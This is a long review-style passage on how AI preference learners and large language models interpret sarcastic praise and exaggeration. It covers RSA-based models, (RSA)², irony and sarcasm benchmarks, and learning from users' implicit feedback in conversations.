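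Norms appear in another recent definition. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) counts a text $u$ as sarcastic when

$$\operatorname{sgn}\big(M_{\text{literal}}(u)\big) \neq \operatorname{sgn}\big(E_{\text{norm}}(C(u))\big)$$

Here $M_{\text{literal}}$ is the valence of the words, $C(u)$ is the situation in which someone would say them, and $E_{\text{norm}}$ is how good or bad that situation is by general social norms. Values very close to zero count as neutral. "Great job" is positive, but a burnt dinner is bad by most people's norms, so the remark counts as sarcastic under this definition.

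However, the definition doesn't account for what the speaker believes or intends. It counts a husband who politely praises an ugly dress as sarcastic, along with an owner who sincerely enjoys charred toast. Although it uses norms for the comparison, it also treats praise and blame symmetrically, as Kao and Goodman's model does. The echo theory can explain the difference between praise and blame because, in that theory, the speaker alludes to the norm.

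### The standard behind sarcastic praise

If sarcastic praise alludes to a standard, a learner can infer that standard as well as the fact that something went wrong. Suppose the assistant starts vacuuming at six in the morning and its owner calls from the bedroom, "Thank you for being so quiet." The assistant can infer that it is being too loud and that its owner wants quiet. The wish for quiet is a lasting preference, and the owner has stated it almost directly.

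A literal learner like that of Sumers and colleagues would attach the praise to quietness, the feature that the remark names, and raise its weight. That happens to be right, but the learner would miss the complaint about the vacuuming. A learner that detected the sarcasm and simply reversed the score would do worse, because it would lower the weight of quietness and conclude that the owner likes noise. Reversing the score works better for "Great job", which names no feature. The literal learner would reward whatever the assistant had just done, and the reversal would correct that mistake.

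The echo theory suggests a rule that works for both remarks. The owner alludes to a standard and rejects the idea that the assistant has met it, so the learner can record that the standard is worth more than the outcome:

$$w^\top \phi(\text{standard}) > w^\top \phi(\text{outcome})$$

This has the same form as an answer to a direct question about which of two things the owner prefers, and preference learners can already use such answers as evidence. In the early vacuuming example, the owner states the standard in the remark. With "Great job", the learner has to infer the standard, a properly cooked dinner, from what the job was.

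People also seem to use both the literal and the intended meaning when they process irony. In her theory of irony as indirect negation, Giora argues that hearers keep both in mind so that they can measure how far the situation has fallen short of what the speaker wanted. In experiments by Giora, Fein and Schwartz, the literal meaning of an ironic sentence was still active two seconds after people had read it, but it had already begun to fade when the same sentence was meant literally.

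The inequality gives an order but not a distance. The strength of the words is a poor guide to the distance because speakers exaggerate standards too. An owner who says "What a perfect dinner!" about a burnt stew doesn't necessarily expect perfection.

People can also echo a standard to mock it, which is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the owner's spouse insists that the forks line up exactly, and the assistant spends ten minutes measuring them while the soup goes cold. The owner says, "Well, thank heavens the forks are straight." Because the forks are straight, the owner must be rejecting the idea that straight forks matter, rather than complaining that the assistant failed to meet the standard. A learner that mistook the echoed standard for the owner's own would keep measuring the forks at future meals.

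## Can a model recognise the figure of speech without knowing the feeling behind it?

The models of remarks about prices and weather explain a false statement by the feeling the speaker wants to convey, so researchers have to decide which feelings to consider and measure how common they are. Kao and Goodman needed ratings of seven emotions before their model could interpret a remark about rain, and those ratings would not help it interpret a remark about dinner.

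Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues object that the motive for a figure of speech is often hard to determine. In one of their examples, John, a teacher, tells the principal that a new student who did badly in her entrance exam "is really sharp." John may be frustrated, joking or checking whether the principal is listening, or he may always talk about students this way. Even without knowing which is true, the principal can see that John thinks the student isn't clever.

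Their model, (RSA)², therefore leaves out the motive. It reasons about the rhetorical strategy, which is how the speaker uses the statement, for example literally, ironically or as hyperbole.

### From strategies to meanings

In the basic RSA model, a statement can convey a meaning only if it is literally true. (RSA)² replaces this test with a rhetorical function, $f_r(c,m,u)$. It gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well a speaker using strategy $r$ in context $c$ can express meaning $m$ with utterance $u$. The three levels of the model are otherwise much the same, except that each now assumes a particular strategy:

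$$L_0(m \mid c,u,r) \propto f_r(c,m,u)\,P(m \mid c)$$

$$S_1(u \mid m,c,r) \propto L_0(m \mid c,u,r)^{\alpha}\,P(u \mid c)$$

$$L_1(m \mid c,u,r) \propto S_1(u \mid m,c,r)\,P(m \mid c)$$

$P(u \mid c)$ is how likely people are to say $u$ in that context, and it replaces the cost of an utterance. The pragmatic listener doesn't know which strategy the speaker is using, so it averages over them:

$$L_1(m \mid c,u) = \sum_r P(r \mid c,u)\,L_1(m \mid c,u,r)$$

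Suppose someone looks out at a blizzard and says "The weather is amazing." Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues use this example with three strategies. The probabilities in the last column are made up.

| Strategy | What "amazing" means under it | Probability of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | Terrible, the opposite | 0.85 |
| Hyperbole | Good, a scaled-down version | 0.10 |
| Literal | Amazing | 0.05 |

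The listener concludes that the speaker finds the weather terrible with probability 0.85, good with probability 0.10 and amazing with probability 0.05. These match the probabilities of the three strategies, because each strategy allows only one meaning. The blizzard makes it very unlikely that the weather is amazing, but this does not lower the probability of the literal reading, because "amazing" is the only meaning the literal strategy allows and so gets all of that strategy's probability. If the three strategies were equally probable, the listener would see a one in three chance that the speaker found the blizzard amazing.

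Almost everything therefore depends on $P(r \mid c,u)$, the probability that this remark in this context is ironic, which (RSA)² takes as an input. In the price model, by contrast, the listener works out from the remark how likely the buyer was to be talking about a feeling.

A designer could calculate the strategy's probability in a similar way. By Bayes' rule, a strategy is probable if people use it often and it leads to a plausible meaning. Suppose people speak ironically 8% of the time and literally otherwise, and that someone facing a blizzard has a 58% chance of finding the weather terrible and a 0.1% chance of finding it amazing. Irony then has a weight of 0.08 × 0.58, or about 0.046, and the literal strategy has a weight of 0.92 × 0.001, or about 0.0009, so there is a 98% chance that the remark is ironic. In their experiments, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues instead assumed the strategies'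 probabilities, took them from people's ratings or asked a language model for them.

### Prices and weather again

For prices, they wrote the rhetorical function by hand. If $u$ is the stated price and $m$ the real one, then

$$f_r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{literal, and } u = m \\ 1 & \text{hyperbole, and } u - m > 10 \\ 1 & \text{understatement, and } m - u > 10 \\ 1 & \text{halo, } |u-m| = 1 \text{ and } u \text{ ends in } 0 \\ 0.001 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

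The 0.001 can change the answer. In the $10,000 kettle example, the prior probabilities of $50, $500 and $10,000 were 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. With the 0.001, a buyer who paid $50 and uses the literal strategy still says "ten thousand dollars" about 7% of the time. Such buyers are 80 times as common as those who paid $10,000, so the listener gives $50 a probability of about 80% even under the literal strategy. In effect, the 0.001 allows for mistakes, so a very implausible price looks like a mistake.

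Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with people's on the data from the original price and weather experiments. The figures are average differences, so lower is better:

| Model | Prices | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Affect-aware model, pragmatic listener | 0.0436 | 0.1278 |
| (RSA)², literal listener | 0.0438 | 0.1647 |
| (RSA)², pragmatic listener | 0.0467 | 0.1229 |

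On prices, (RSA)² does almost as well as the affect-aware model without using any data about feelings. The researchers attribute its slightly larger error to their assumption that all four strategies were equally likely whatever the buyer said. A buyer who says a kettle cost $51 almost certainly means it literally, but the model still gives understatement a probability of 25%, so it assigns some probability to much higher prices.

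On weather, (RSA)² does slightly better than the affect-aware model, but it relied on people to recognise the irony. Its strategy probabilities were the irony ratings from Kao and Goodman's second experiment. The affect-aware model did not use those ratings.

The researchers trained a small neural network to produce the rhetorical function for weather, rather than writing it by hand, using 60% of the data on how people had interpreted the remarks. The network has about 350 adjustable numbers, whereas Kao and Goodman fitted three. It identifies each picture only by its position in the list of nine, so what it learned would not apply to a tenth. The original objection to affect-aware models was that they need a new space of feelings for each setting, but (RSA)² in this form needs a new rhetorical function for each one.

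Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also prove that (RSA)² can reproduce any affect-aware model by treating each communicative goal as a strategy. The reverse is not true, because in an affect-aware model each meaning is either compatible with an utterance or not, which limits the beliefs the literal listener can reach. The rhetorical function in (RSA)² can take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the framework more flexible, but it predicts very little until someone chooses the function.

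### Fifty short stories

A language model might be able to supply the function and the probabilities for any setting. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested this with stories in which a character makes a remark and the reader chooses its meaning from four options. They started from PragMega, an existing test with 25 ironic stories, including one about John and the student. Mistral-7B, a small language model, gave a 99% probability to the option that the student is smart.

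Their expanded version, PragMega+, adds 25 new ironic stories and pairs every ironic story with a sincere version. In one ironic story, Bruce comes home to find that his children have not cleaned their room, and says "I love how clean your room is." In the sincere version, they have cleaned it and he says the same thing, so his wording doesn't help tell the two apart. The final test used 25 ironic and 25 sincere stories.

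Mistral-7B supplied most of the probabilities by answering multiple-choice questions. One question was whether the speaker was sincere. The researchers avoided the word "irony" because it made the answers worse. Another question was what the speaker meant, with an instruction to assume either that the speaker was sincere or that they meant the opposite of what they said. A second small model, Llama-8B, generated 50 other things the speaker might have said.

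These are the average probabilities that each method gave to the correct meaning:

| Method | Ironic remarks | Sincere remarks | All remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Best version of (RSA)² | Above 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

(RSA)² is much better on ironic remarks but clearly worse on sincere ones, because Mistral-7B is poor at recognising sincerity. When a remark was ironic, the model gave irony an average probability of 0.88, but when a remark was sincere, it gave sincerity only 0.55, barely above chance. When given the correct strategy (irony or sincerity), it assigned the correct meaning a probability of 0.92 for ironic remarks and 0.95 for sincere ones. Its main difficulty was therefore recognising the strategy rather than interpreting the remark.

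The best version of (RSA)² uses the more probable strategy and ignores the other. When the literal listener averaged over both strategies instead, it gave the correct meaning a probability of 0.74, almost the same as Mistral-7B alone.

The overall improvement also depends on half of the remarks being ironic. The averages imply that the best version of (RSA)² scored roughly 0.9 on ironic remarks. If 8% of remarks were ironic, as in Gibbs's recordings of friends, Mistral-7B alone would average about 0.91 and (RSA)² about 0.78. On these figures, (RSA)² averages higher than Mistral-7B alone only if more than about 30% of remarks are ironic.

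A better judge of sincerity would lower that threshold, but the problem extends beyond one small model. *SEVADE* (2025) describes a sarcasm detector in which several language-model agents analyse a text from different angles. The detector's most common error is to label sincere texts as sarcastic, and the paper notes that similar advanced detectors do the same. In one case, it mistook an ordinary rhetorical question in a debate for sarcasm.

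### How much the reasoning contributes

(RSA)² is a theory about listeners who reason about speakers, but most of its pragmatic listener's gain came from the prior and little from the recursive reasoning. The prior is Mistral-7B's guess at what the character is likely to convey, given the story but not the remark. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed it, the pragmatic listener's average probability for the correct meaning fell from 0.84 to 0.51 in the version that picks one strategy, and from 0.80 to 0.44 in the version that averages. Removing the information about how likely people are to say each utterance made almost no difference.

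In the version that picks one strategy, the literal listener scored 0.85 without reasoning about the speaker, and adding that reasoning did not help, even with the prior in place. The researchers attribute this to the alternatives that Llama-8B generated, many of which stated the speaker's meaning plainly, such as "Her scores were well below average" for John's remark. A speaker who thinks the student isn't clever then has many good ways to say so, and is less likely to choose any particular one, including "This one is really sharp." The listener treats this as evidence against the correct meaning. The researchers suggest generating alternatives for each possible meaning, which might make the reasoning more useful.

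As in the weather experiment, the results depended largely on the prior, a guess based on the situation, which can be badly mistaken. The researchers tried to discover rhetorical strategies automatically by generating alternative remarks and grouping those with similar wording. This method gave the correct meaning a probability of 0.91 on ironic remarks but at most 0.41 on sincere ones. Without the prior, the probability for sincere remarks was below 0.04, far worse than choosing among the four options at random.

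### Work since (RSA)²

Larger language models may not need this kind of support to recognise irony. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested newer models on the irony questions from the original PragMega. Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 97% correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 80% and the small Llama-3-8B 53%. More than 84% of the models' errors on irony were literal readings, the kind of error (RSA)² reduces. But the original irony questions have no matching sincere versions, so a model that treated every remark as ironic would also score well.

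*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) also uses language models inside an explicit theory of the listener. The system proposes several interpretations of a remark and judges which of Grice's maxims the speaker has broken. For example, if someone asks how Alex's performance went and Betsy replies "Alex sang a song", she has said too little, which suggests the performance was dull.

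This system chose the intended meaning more often than the same language models did when asked directly, but the improvement came mostly from the weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the improvement remained when the researchers left out the maxims or replaced them with irrelevant statements such as "the answer is relevant to building a house." Proposing interpretations seems to help even without a good theory of why the speaker chose those words. That could be useful to a household assistant, which won't have four possible meanings to choose from.

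*Assertion and Belief* (2026) changes RSA in a way that resembles the rhetorical function. It studies Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying something like "It's raining, but I don't believe it." In its model, the speaker can say whatever the norms of a particular speech act allow, even if it is not literally true. None of these works applies (RSA)² to learning what people want.

### What a preference learner gives up

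Leaving out the feeling loses little information when the remark is itself an evaluation. Suppose "Great job" could mean anything from a terrible job to a great one. If the learner infers that the owner means a terrible job, it has the direction of the preference, but not how serious the complaint is.

Exaggeration is different because the intended meaning may not include the preference. If the owner says that a kettle cost $10,000, (RSA)² can infer that it probably cost $50 or $500. It does not infer whether the owner was annoyed by the price or impressed by the kettle, whereas the affect-aware model at least infers the annoyance.

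(RSA)² also gives little information about the strength of a preference. Its hyperbole function for prices treats every price more than $10 below the stated one as equally suitable. A similar function for "I'd kill for a coffee" would rule out the literal reading but barely change the learner's estimate of how much the owner wants coffee.

*CEI* (2026) tests the inference that (RSA)² omits, by asking what the speaker in each scenario feels. Some of its scenarios are sarcastic, such as "Oh sure, because that went well last time." In others the signals conflict, as when someone says "I'm fine" while crying. Recognising a figure of speech would not be enough there, because the speaker may be hiding a feeling rather than speaking ironically.

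A designer could add feelings to the meanings in (RSA)², so that the model infers both the price of the kettle and how the owner felt about it. But someone would have to list and measure the feelings for each setting, which is the work (RSA)² was meant to avoid. This might be worth doing for exaggerations but unnecessary for sarcastic praise, where the intended meaning already shows whether the feeling is positive or negative.

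For praise, the greater problem is misreading sincere speakers. A learner that assigns a probability of 0.77 to the correct meaning and nearly all the rest to its opposite would, on average, count sincere praise at only about half its true strength. An owner who always means what they say would be better off with the literal learner.

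## Do large language models understand exaggeration and sarcasm?

Mistral-7B, the small language model that often misread sincere praise in the (RSA)² experiments, is far from the best available. Anyone building a preference learner today would probably give the remark and the situation to a much larger model and ask it what the owner wants.

Understanding a remark could mean labelling it as sarcastic, stating what the speaker meant, or judging how strongly the speaker feels. Only the last two reveal much about the speaker's preferences. A learner could correctly label "Thank you for being so quiet" as sarcastic without knowing that the speaker wants quiet. But many tests measure only labelling, perhaps because it is the easiest to score.

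### Labelling a text as sarcastic

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven large language models with smaller models trained specifically to detect sarcasm, using six collections of texts, mostly tweets and online debates. The large models received only a prompt, which sometimes included a few examples. The smaller models did better overall, and GPT-4 was the best of the large models. Giving the large models examples helped more than asking them to reason step by step. Zhang and colleagues say this is because people recognise sarcasm intuitively.

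The smaller models had an advantage because their training included many texts labelled in the same way as the test. GPT-4 Turbo still scored higher than one of them, RoBERTa, on one set of debates, with 78.7 out of 100 against 69.9. It did less well on iSarcasmEval, in which the writers labelled their own texts.

Later systems divide the work among several language-model agents. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* defines sarcasm by comparing a remark's tone with social norms. Four agents imagine the situation behind the remark and make this comparison, while a fifth infers the speaker's intention. A simple statistical formula then turns the results into a probability of sarcasm. The system scored higher than earlier methods on standard tests. *RAM-SD* (2026) also uses several agents, on the grounds that sarcasm requires a range of skills that a uniform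 approach handles poorly.

These systems are built to produce a label, but some of their intermediate results, such as how good or bad the situation is, could be more useful to a preference learner. A household assistant would also have less need to imagine the situation, since it can often observe it directly.

High scores for labelling sarcasm can be misleading. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) found in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* that models labelled synthetic sarcasm almost perfectly but did no better than chance on real human speech. They concluded that the models relied on statistical patterns typical of machine-generated text. Sarcasm detectors should therefore be tested on remarks made by real people.

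### Stating what the speaker meant

Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, tested labelling and interpretation on the same remarks. They wrote 14 versions of each of ten short stories. In one story, Amy and Cathy sing in an opera, and afterwards Amy says, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The versions differ in how well the show went, from long applause to booing, and in whom Amy is talking to. The researchers put the stories, in Chinese, to 300 people and ten language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the shares of correct answers:

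| Question | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Does the speaker think things went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% |

The models were worse than people at labelling irony but better at working out what the speaker believed and intended. Their main labelling mistake was calling too many remarks ironic. The published statistics imply that people called about 38% of the non-ironic remarks ironic, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for between 62% and 73%.

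Some of these mistakes would not matter to a preference learner. In one version, Amy makes her remark to a strict director who might dismiss her for singing badly. The models recognised that she wanted the director to believe her, but they still tended to call the lie ironic. Amy thinks the show went badly whether she is lying or being ironic, so a learner that confused the two would still get her opinion right.

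Mistakes about sincere praise matter more. When Cathy sang one solo off key and the applause was brief, the models' average irony rating was at least 0.93 out of 1. People gave only 0.85 even when the audience booed. An owner who calls a slightly overcooked dinner "superb" may simply be pleased with it, but a learner that relied on the irony label would probably record a complaint. Asking the model what the speaker thinks of the result would be safer, and the models answered that question best.

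The strongest evidence for newer models comes from PILAPS, the test on which Gemini-3.5-Flash interpreted 97% of ironic remarks correctly. That figure is for stories written for research. Cao and colleagues also took exchanges from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, shortened the surrounding scenes and changed the characters' names. The results for irony in English were:

| | Written stories | Sitcom dialogue |
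|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 48% |
| Ten native speakers | Not tested | 85% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model in the test, again scored 95% on dialogue from a Chinese sitcom, while native speakers scored 90%. This suggests it is at least as good as people at choosing what an ironic character means. The weaker models did worse than people, which matters if a household device has to run a small model to save money or keep conversations private.

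All the models chose from a list of possible meanings, which is easier than coming up with the right one themselves, and the irony questions don't test whether the models tend to mistake sincere remarks for irony. However, the researchers switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the scores may not reflect how well these models do in normal use.

### Interpreting exaggerated prices

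Exaggeration has proved harder for language models to understand. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated Kao and colleagues' price experiments on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They kept the questions, including those about typical prices and how people feel about them, as close to the originals as possible, and averaged ten answers to each.

The table gives correlations with people's answers. The last four rows all concern what a stated price means.

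| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely each price is | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Whether a buyer would find it expensive | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Interpretation without help | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| With a full worked example | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| With an example about typical prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| With an example about speakers' goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

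The models' background knowledge was close to people's, but their interpretations were not. They tended to take stated prices literally, and only Claude consistently became more likely to infer exaggeration as the price rose. People treat round numbers as less exact than sharp ones, an effect called the pragmatic halo, but the models did the reverse.

In the worked example, Anne says that her new toaster cost $1,000. Its explanation was that Anne might want to convey the price, her feeling about it or both, but toasters rarely cost so much, so she was probably exaggerating because she was upset. The example brought all three models closer to people, though it barely helped Claude.

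Tsvilodub and colleagues describe the partial examples as about as helpful as the full one. But in their figures, the example about typical prices helped every model more than the full example did, and the example about goals helped less. So the models seem to have benefited mainly from a reminder that toasters don't cost $1,000. The comparison isn't quite fair to the full example, because its published version ends by judging whether Anne found the toaster expensive, while the partial examples end by estimating a price, as the test required.

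The researchers got better results by doing the reasoning outside the language model. When they put each language model's estimates of prices and feelings into the RSA model of Kao and colleagues, the RSA model's predictions correlated with people's answers at above 0.9. When the language models also supplied the probabilities of what a speaker would say, the correlations fell to between 0.76 and 0.80. The researchers adjusted two settings to fit people's answers, as Kao and colleagues had done, so these correlations are somewhat inflated. Still, the results suggest that a designer could take background knowledge from a language model and use explicit formulas for the inference.

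Those three language models are now several generations old. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, reran the price experiment as part of a collection of 258 psychology experiments. The answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a squared correlation of 0.39 with the original participants' answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. When 30 new people took the same test, their squared correlation was 0.79, or a correlation of about 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore did about as well without help as the older models did with the full worked example, and clearly worse than a new group of people. (The two papers may not have scored the answers in exactly the same way.)

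Wu and colleagues examine one question in detail, which they chose because the models' answers were so unlike people's. In it, Fred says his new laptop cost $51. On average, people gave a 19% chance that this was the exact price and spread the rest over prices up to about $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave $51 a probability of 100% every time, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 90–95% in half of its answers and rated every price equally likely in the other half.

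Fred is fictional, so there is no true price, and the people aren't necessarily right. But a probability of 100% is dangerous in a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because no later evidence can change it. If Fred complains the next day that the laptop used up much of his savings, the learner will still believe that it cost $51.

Asking a model the same question several times and counting its answers is also a poor way to measure uncertainty. Across the text experiments in *CogGym*, models' repeated answers varied much less than people's answers. Wu and colleagues got closer to the real spread by asking the model to estimate how a group of people would answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reduced the median error from 0.29 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A preference learner could similarly use a model to estimate what share of listeners would take a remark as a complaint.

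### Judging how strongly the speaker feels

None of these tests requires a model to use an exaggerated or sarcastic remark to estimate how much someone wants something. The closest evidence, on related abilities, is mostly discouraging.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a version of the second price experiment to test whether the models, like people, infer more annoyance from an exaggerated price than from an accurate one. GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished the two and overestimated annoyance in both cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro distinguished them better but also overestimated annoyance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred more annoyance from accurate prices than from exaggerated ones. A learner that relied on Claude's answers would have treated exaggeration as a sign that the buyer minded the price less.

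Some kinds of sarcasm suggest stronger feelings than others. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) sorts 690 lines of television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm and a non-sarcastic category. "Raging" sarcasm expresses intense anger, as in "I love being yelled at in meetings!" "Deadpan" sarcasm has a flat, emotionless tone that reveals little about the speaker's feelings. The other types are self-deprecating, brooding, polite, obnoxious and manic.

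Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the five language models, with 57% of its labels correct when it reasoned step by step. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the scores imply that about half the lines were not sarcastic, and a model that always said so would have been right about half the time. When the models were wrong, they often fell back on "deadpan" or "not sarcastic". These are the share of lines in four of the categories that Claude labelled correctly with each of two prompts, and the share on which an extra human reader agreed with the original labels:

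| Type of line | Step-by-step reasoning | Naming the emotions first | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raging | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Polite | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Not sarcastic | 91% | 66% | 95% |

The second prompt asked Claude to identify the emotion of the situation and of the remark before choosing a label. It helped with most types of sarcasm, but Claude then mistook a third of the sincere lines for sarcasm. (RSA)² had the same trade-off.

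A learner that confuses raging sarcasm with deadpan could treat a furious complaint as a dry aside. But people also found deadpan sarcasm hard to identify, and Gao and colleagues point out that some types of sarcasm depend heavily on tone of voice, which text doesn't convey.

*CEI* tests directly whether models can identify what a speaker feels. For each of 300 scenes, three trained readers chose the speaker's emotion from a list of eight. The best of seven language models matched the majority's choice 25% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, compared with a human benchmark of 54%. But all three readers chose the same emotion in only 14% of scenes. In one scene, someone whose sibling keeps avoiding their turn to cook says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again." One reader chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy. Even a model that inferred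 feelings well would score badly against labels this inconsistent, so the 25% probably understates models' ability.

Models can also lose information about strength when the words are literal. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku instructions to change how it allocated resources. The instructions used ten words for the size of the change, from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten words produced only five different typical amounts, and the four weakest words all produced the same one. As the system approached its capacity, the choice of word stopped making a difference. People may not distinguish sharply between "slightly" and "somewhat" either, but the result suggests that a designer should check how a model turns words into numbers before using those numbers as weights.

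### What the tests leave out

The newest models in these tests appeared in the first half of 2026, and newer ones, which may do better, have since replaced them. Wu and colleagues found that larger and more recent models matched people's judgements more closely, but that this match improved much more slowly than performance in mathematics and programming. A model that excels at mathematics therefore may not interpret exaggeration as people do.

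The tests also supply most of the context a listener needs. The story about Amy, for example, is only a few sentences long and states outright that the singers were off key. But an owner's remark about dinner may depend on a conversation from last month or a family joke. A model with access to those conversations might do better than the scores suggest, but it would have to recognise which of them mattered.

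Researchers or outside readers, rather than the speakers, supplied most of the answers counted as correct. This matters more for real remarks, which readers often misjudge, than for invented stories, where the writer can decide what a character means.

Most of the tests are in English, and some are in Chinese. In PILAPS, which covers several kinds of indirect speech, the four models from English-speaking developers averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four from Chinese developers did slightly better in Chinese. English usage also varies. *The Register Gap* (2026) explains that Nigerian speakers often signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English to Pidgin, a cue that standard English tests miss.

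Finally, the models may have seen some of the material in training. PILAPS and *Sarc7* both use dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and transcripts of the show are available online. Cao and colleagues changed the names but kept the characters' wording. The original price experiment dates from 2014 and appears in textbooks and programming tutorials.

Wu and colleagues looked for signs that models had seen the experiments in training by showing them materials from 175 experiments and asking which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact title 29 times. Its responses in the experiments were not significantly closer to people's when it recalled the title more accurately. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could have learned the usual interpretation of a scene without being able to name its paper.

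## What happens when AI systems are trained on users' remarks?

A model that can explain a sarcastic remark when asked may still learn the wrong thing from that remark in training. When people chat with an AI assistant, their next message often shows what they thought of its last answer. They thank it, correct it, or rephrase their request. Researchers call these signs implicit feedback, which is attractive as training data because users produce it without stopping to rate the answer.

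The regression learner that took "Great job" as praise for burning the dinner stored a wrong weight. Training a language model on such a remark changes the model itself, so mistaking sarcasm for praise can make it give more answers like the one the user criticized.

### Three ways to learn from a reply

The simplest method is to ask a language model whether a user's reply is positive or negative. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested this in a game where a person sees ten abstract shapes and has to get a model to select three to five of them. The person describes the shapes over up to 20 turns, with replies such as "good" or "try again". After each round of games, the original version of the same model judged each reply. The prompt listed "good", "yes", "okay" and simply moving on as signs of positive feedback, and "no", "undo" and "don't"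 as signs of negative feedback. The researchers then trained the model on the moves that had received positive replies.

Over six rounds, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%. The researchers tested the untrained version again in the last round, and it succeeded in only 33% of games, so the rise was not simply due to players getting better at explaining.

This method would label a sarcastic "good job" as positive, because the phrase contains one of the listed words and the judging model, which receives only text, can't check the selected shapes against the description. The most successful version also ignored negative replies, so later complaints could not cancel a misreading. Another version counted a positive reply as +1 and a negative one as −0.1, so it would take about ten complaints to offset one misread remark. None of this did visible harm in the game. When the judging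 model labeled a reply positive, it was right more than 90% of the time, if neutral replies count as correct. But players who wanted to finish a game had little reason to be sarcastic.

The method in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) doesn't need real replies. The researchers wrote 30 approving replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and 30 disapproving ones, such as "What are you trying to say?" They then calculated how likely a language model thinks a user would be to write each one after a given answer. The score for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is

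$$s(x,y) = \operatorname{mean}\,\log p(f^+ \mid x,y) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}\,\log p(f^- \mid x,y)$$

where $f^+$ stands for the approving replies and $f^-$ for the disapproving ones. With the small model Llama-3-8B, this score picked the better of two answers 66% of the time on average across eight tests, where guessing would give 50%. With the approving replies alone, it managed only 55%.

Here sarcasm comes from the language model's training text. One of the approving replies is "Great job adhering to my instructions." If people often write such things after someone has ignored their instructions, the model will assign the reply a fairly high probability after a bad answer.

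Subtracting the log probability of complaint from that of praise gives some protection against sarcasm. Suppose a good answer draws praise 10% of the time and a complaint 1% of the time, so its score is log 10, or about 2.3. A bad answer draws a complaint 20% of the time. If it draws praise only 0.5% of the time, all from sincere mistakes, its score is about −3.7. If sarcasm raises that praise to 4%, the score rises to about −1.6, still far below the good answer's. The order would reverse only if the bad answer drew more than ten times as much praise as complaint. A method that scores answers only by how likely praise is would reverse the order once the bad answer drew praise more than 10% of the time.

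Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do use real replies, but without labelling them as positive or negative. They give the model the original request again, this time with the user's next message added and an instruction to use it as a guide. Then they check how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer that the model originally gave:

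$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the token, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." When given this objection, a model that interprets it correctly should be less likely to continue after "YES".

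This method could handle some sarcasm well. If a user responds to a rambling answer with "Thank you for being so brief", the model should write a shorter answer whether or not it notices the sarcasm, because the remark names what the user wants. The effect of a bare "Great job" is harder to predict. The model might aim for an answer that deserves the praise, in which case training would discourage a bad answer. Or it might treat the praise as approval of the answer it gave, in which case training would reinforce that answer.

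Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward function. One assumption is that the model follows Bayes' rule when it treats the user's next message as evidence about the answer. Applied strictly, though, the rule would make a complaint evidence for the kind of answer that usually provokes it. The method works on complaints because the model uses them as guidance, so the proof gives little reason to expect that it will handle sarcasm correctly.

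In experiments, training the language model Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9. Those conversations came from a collection chosen for its feedback. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised the score to 50.7. These gains are small, but the conversations came from real users, so any sarcasm in them was not enough to cancel the gains.

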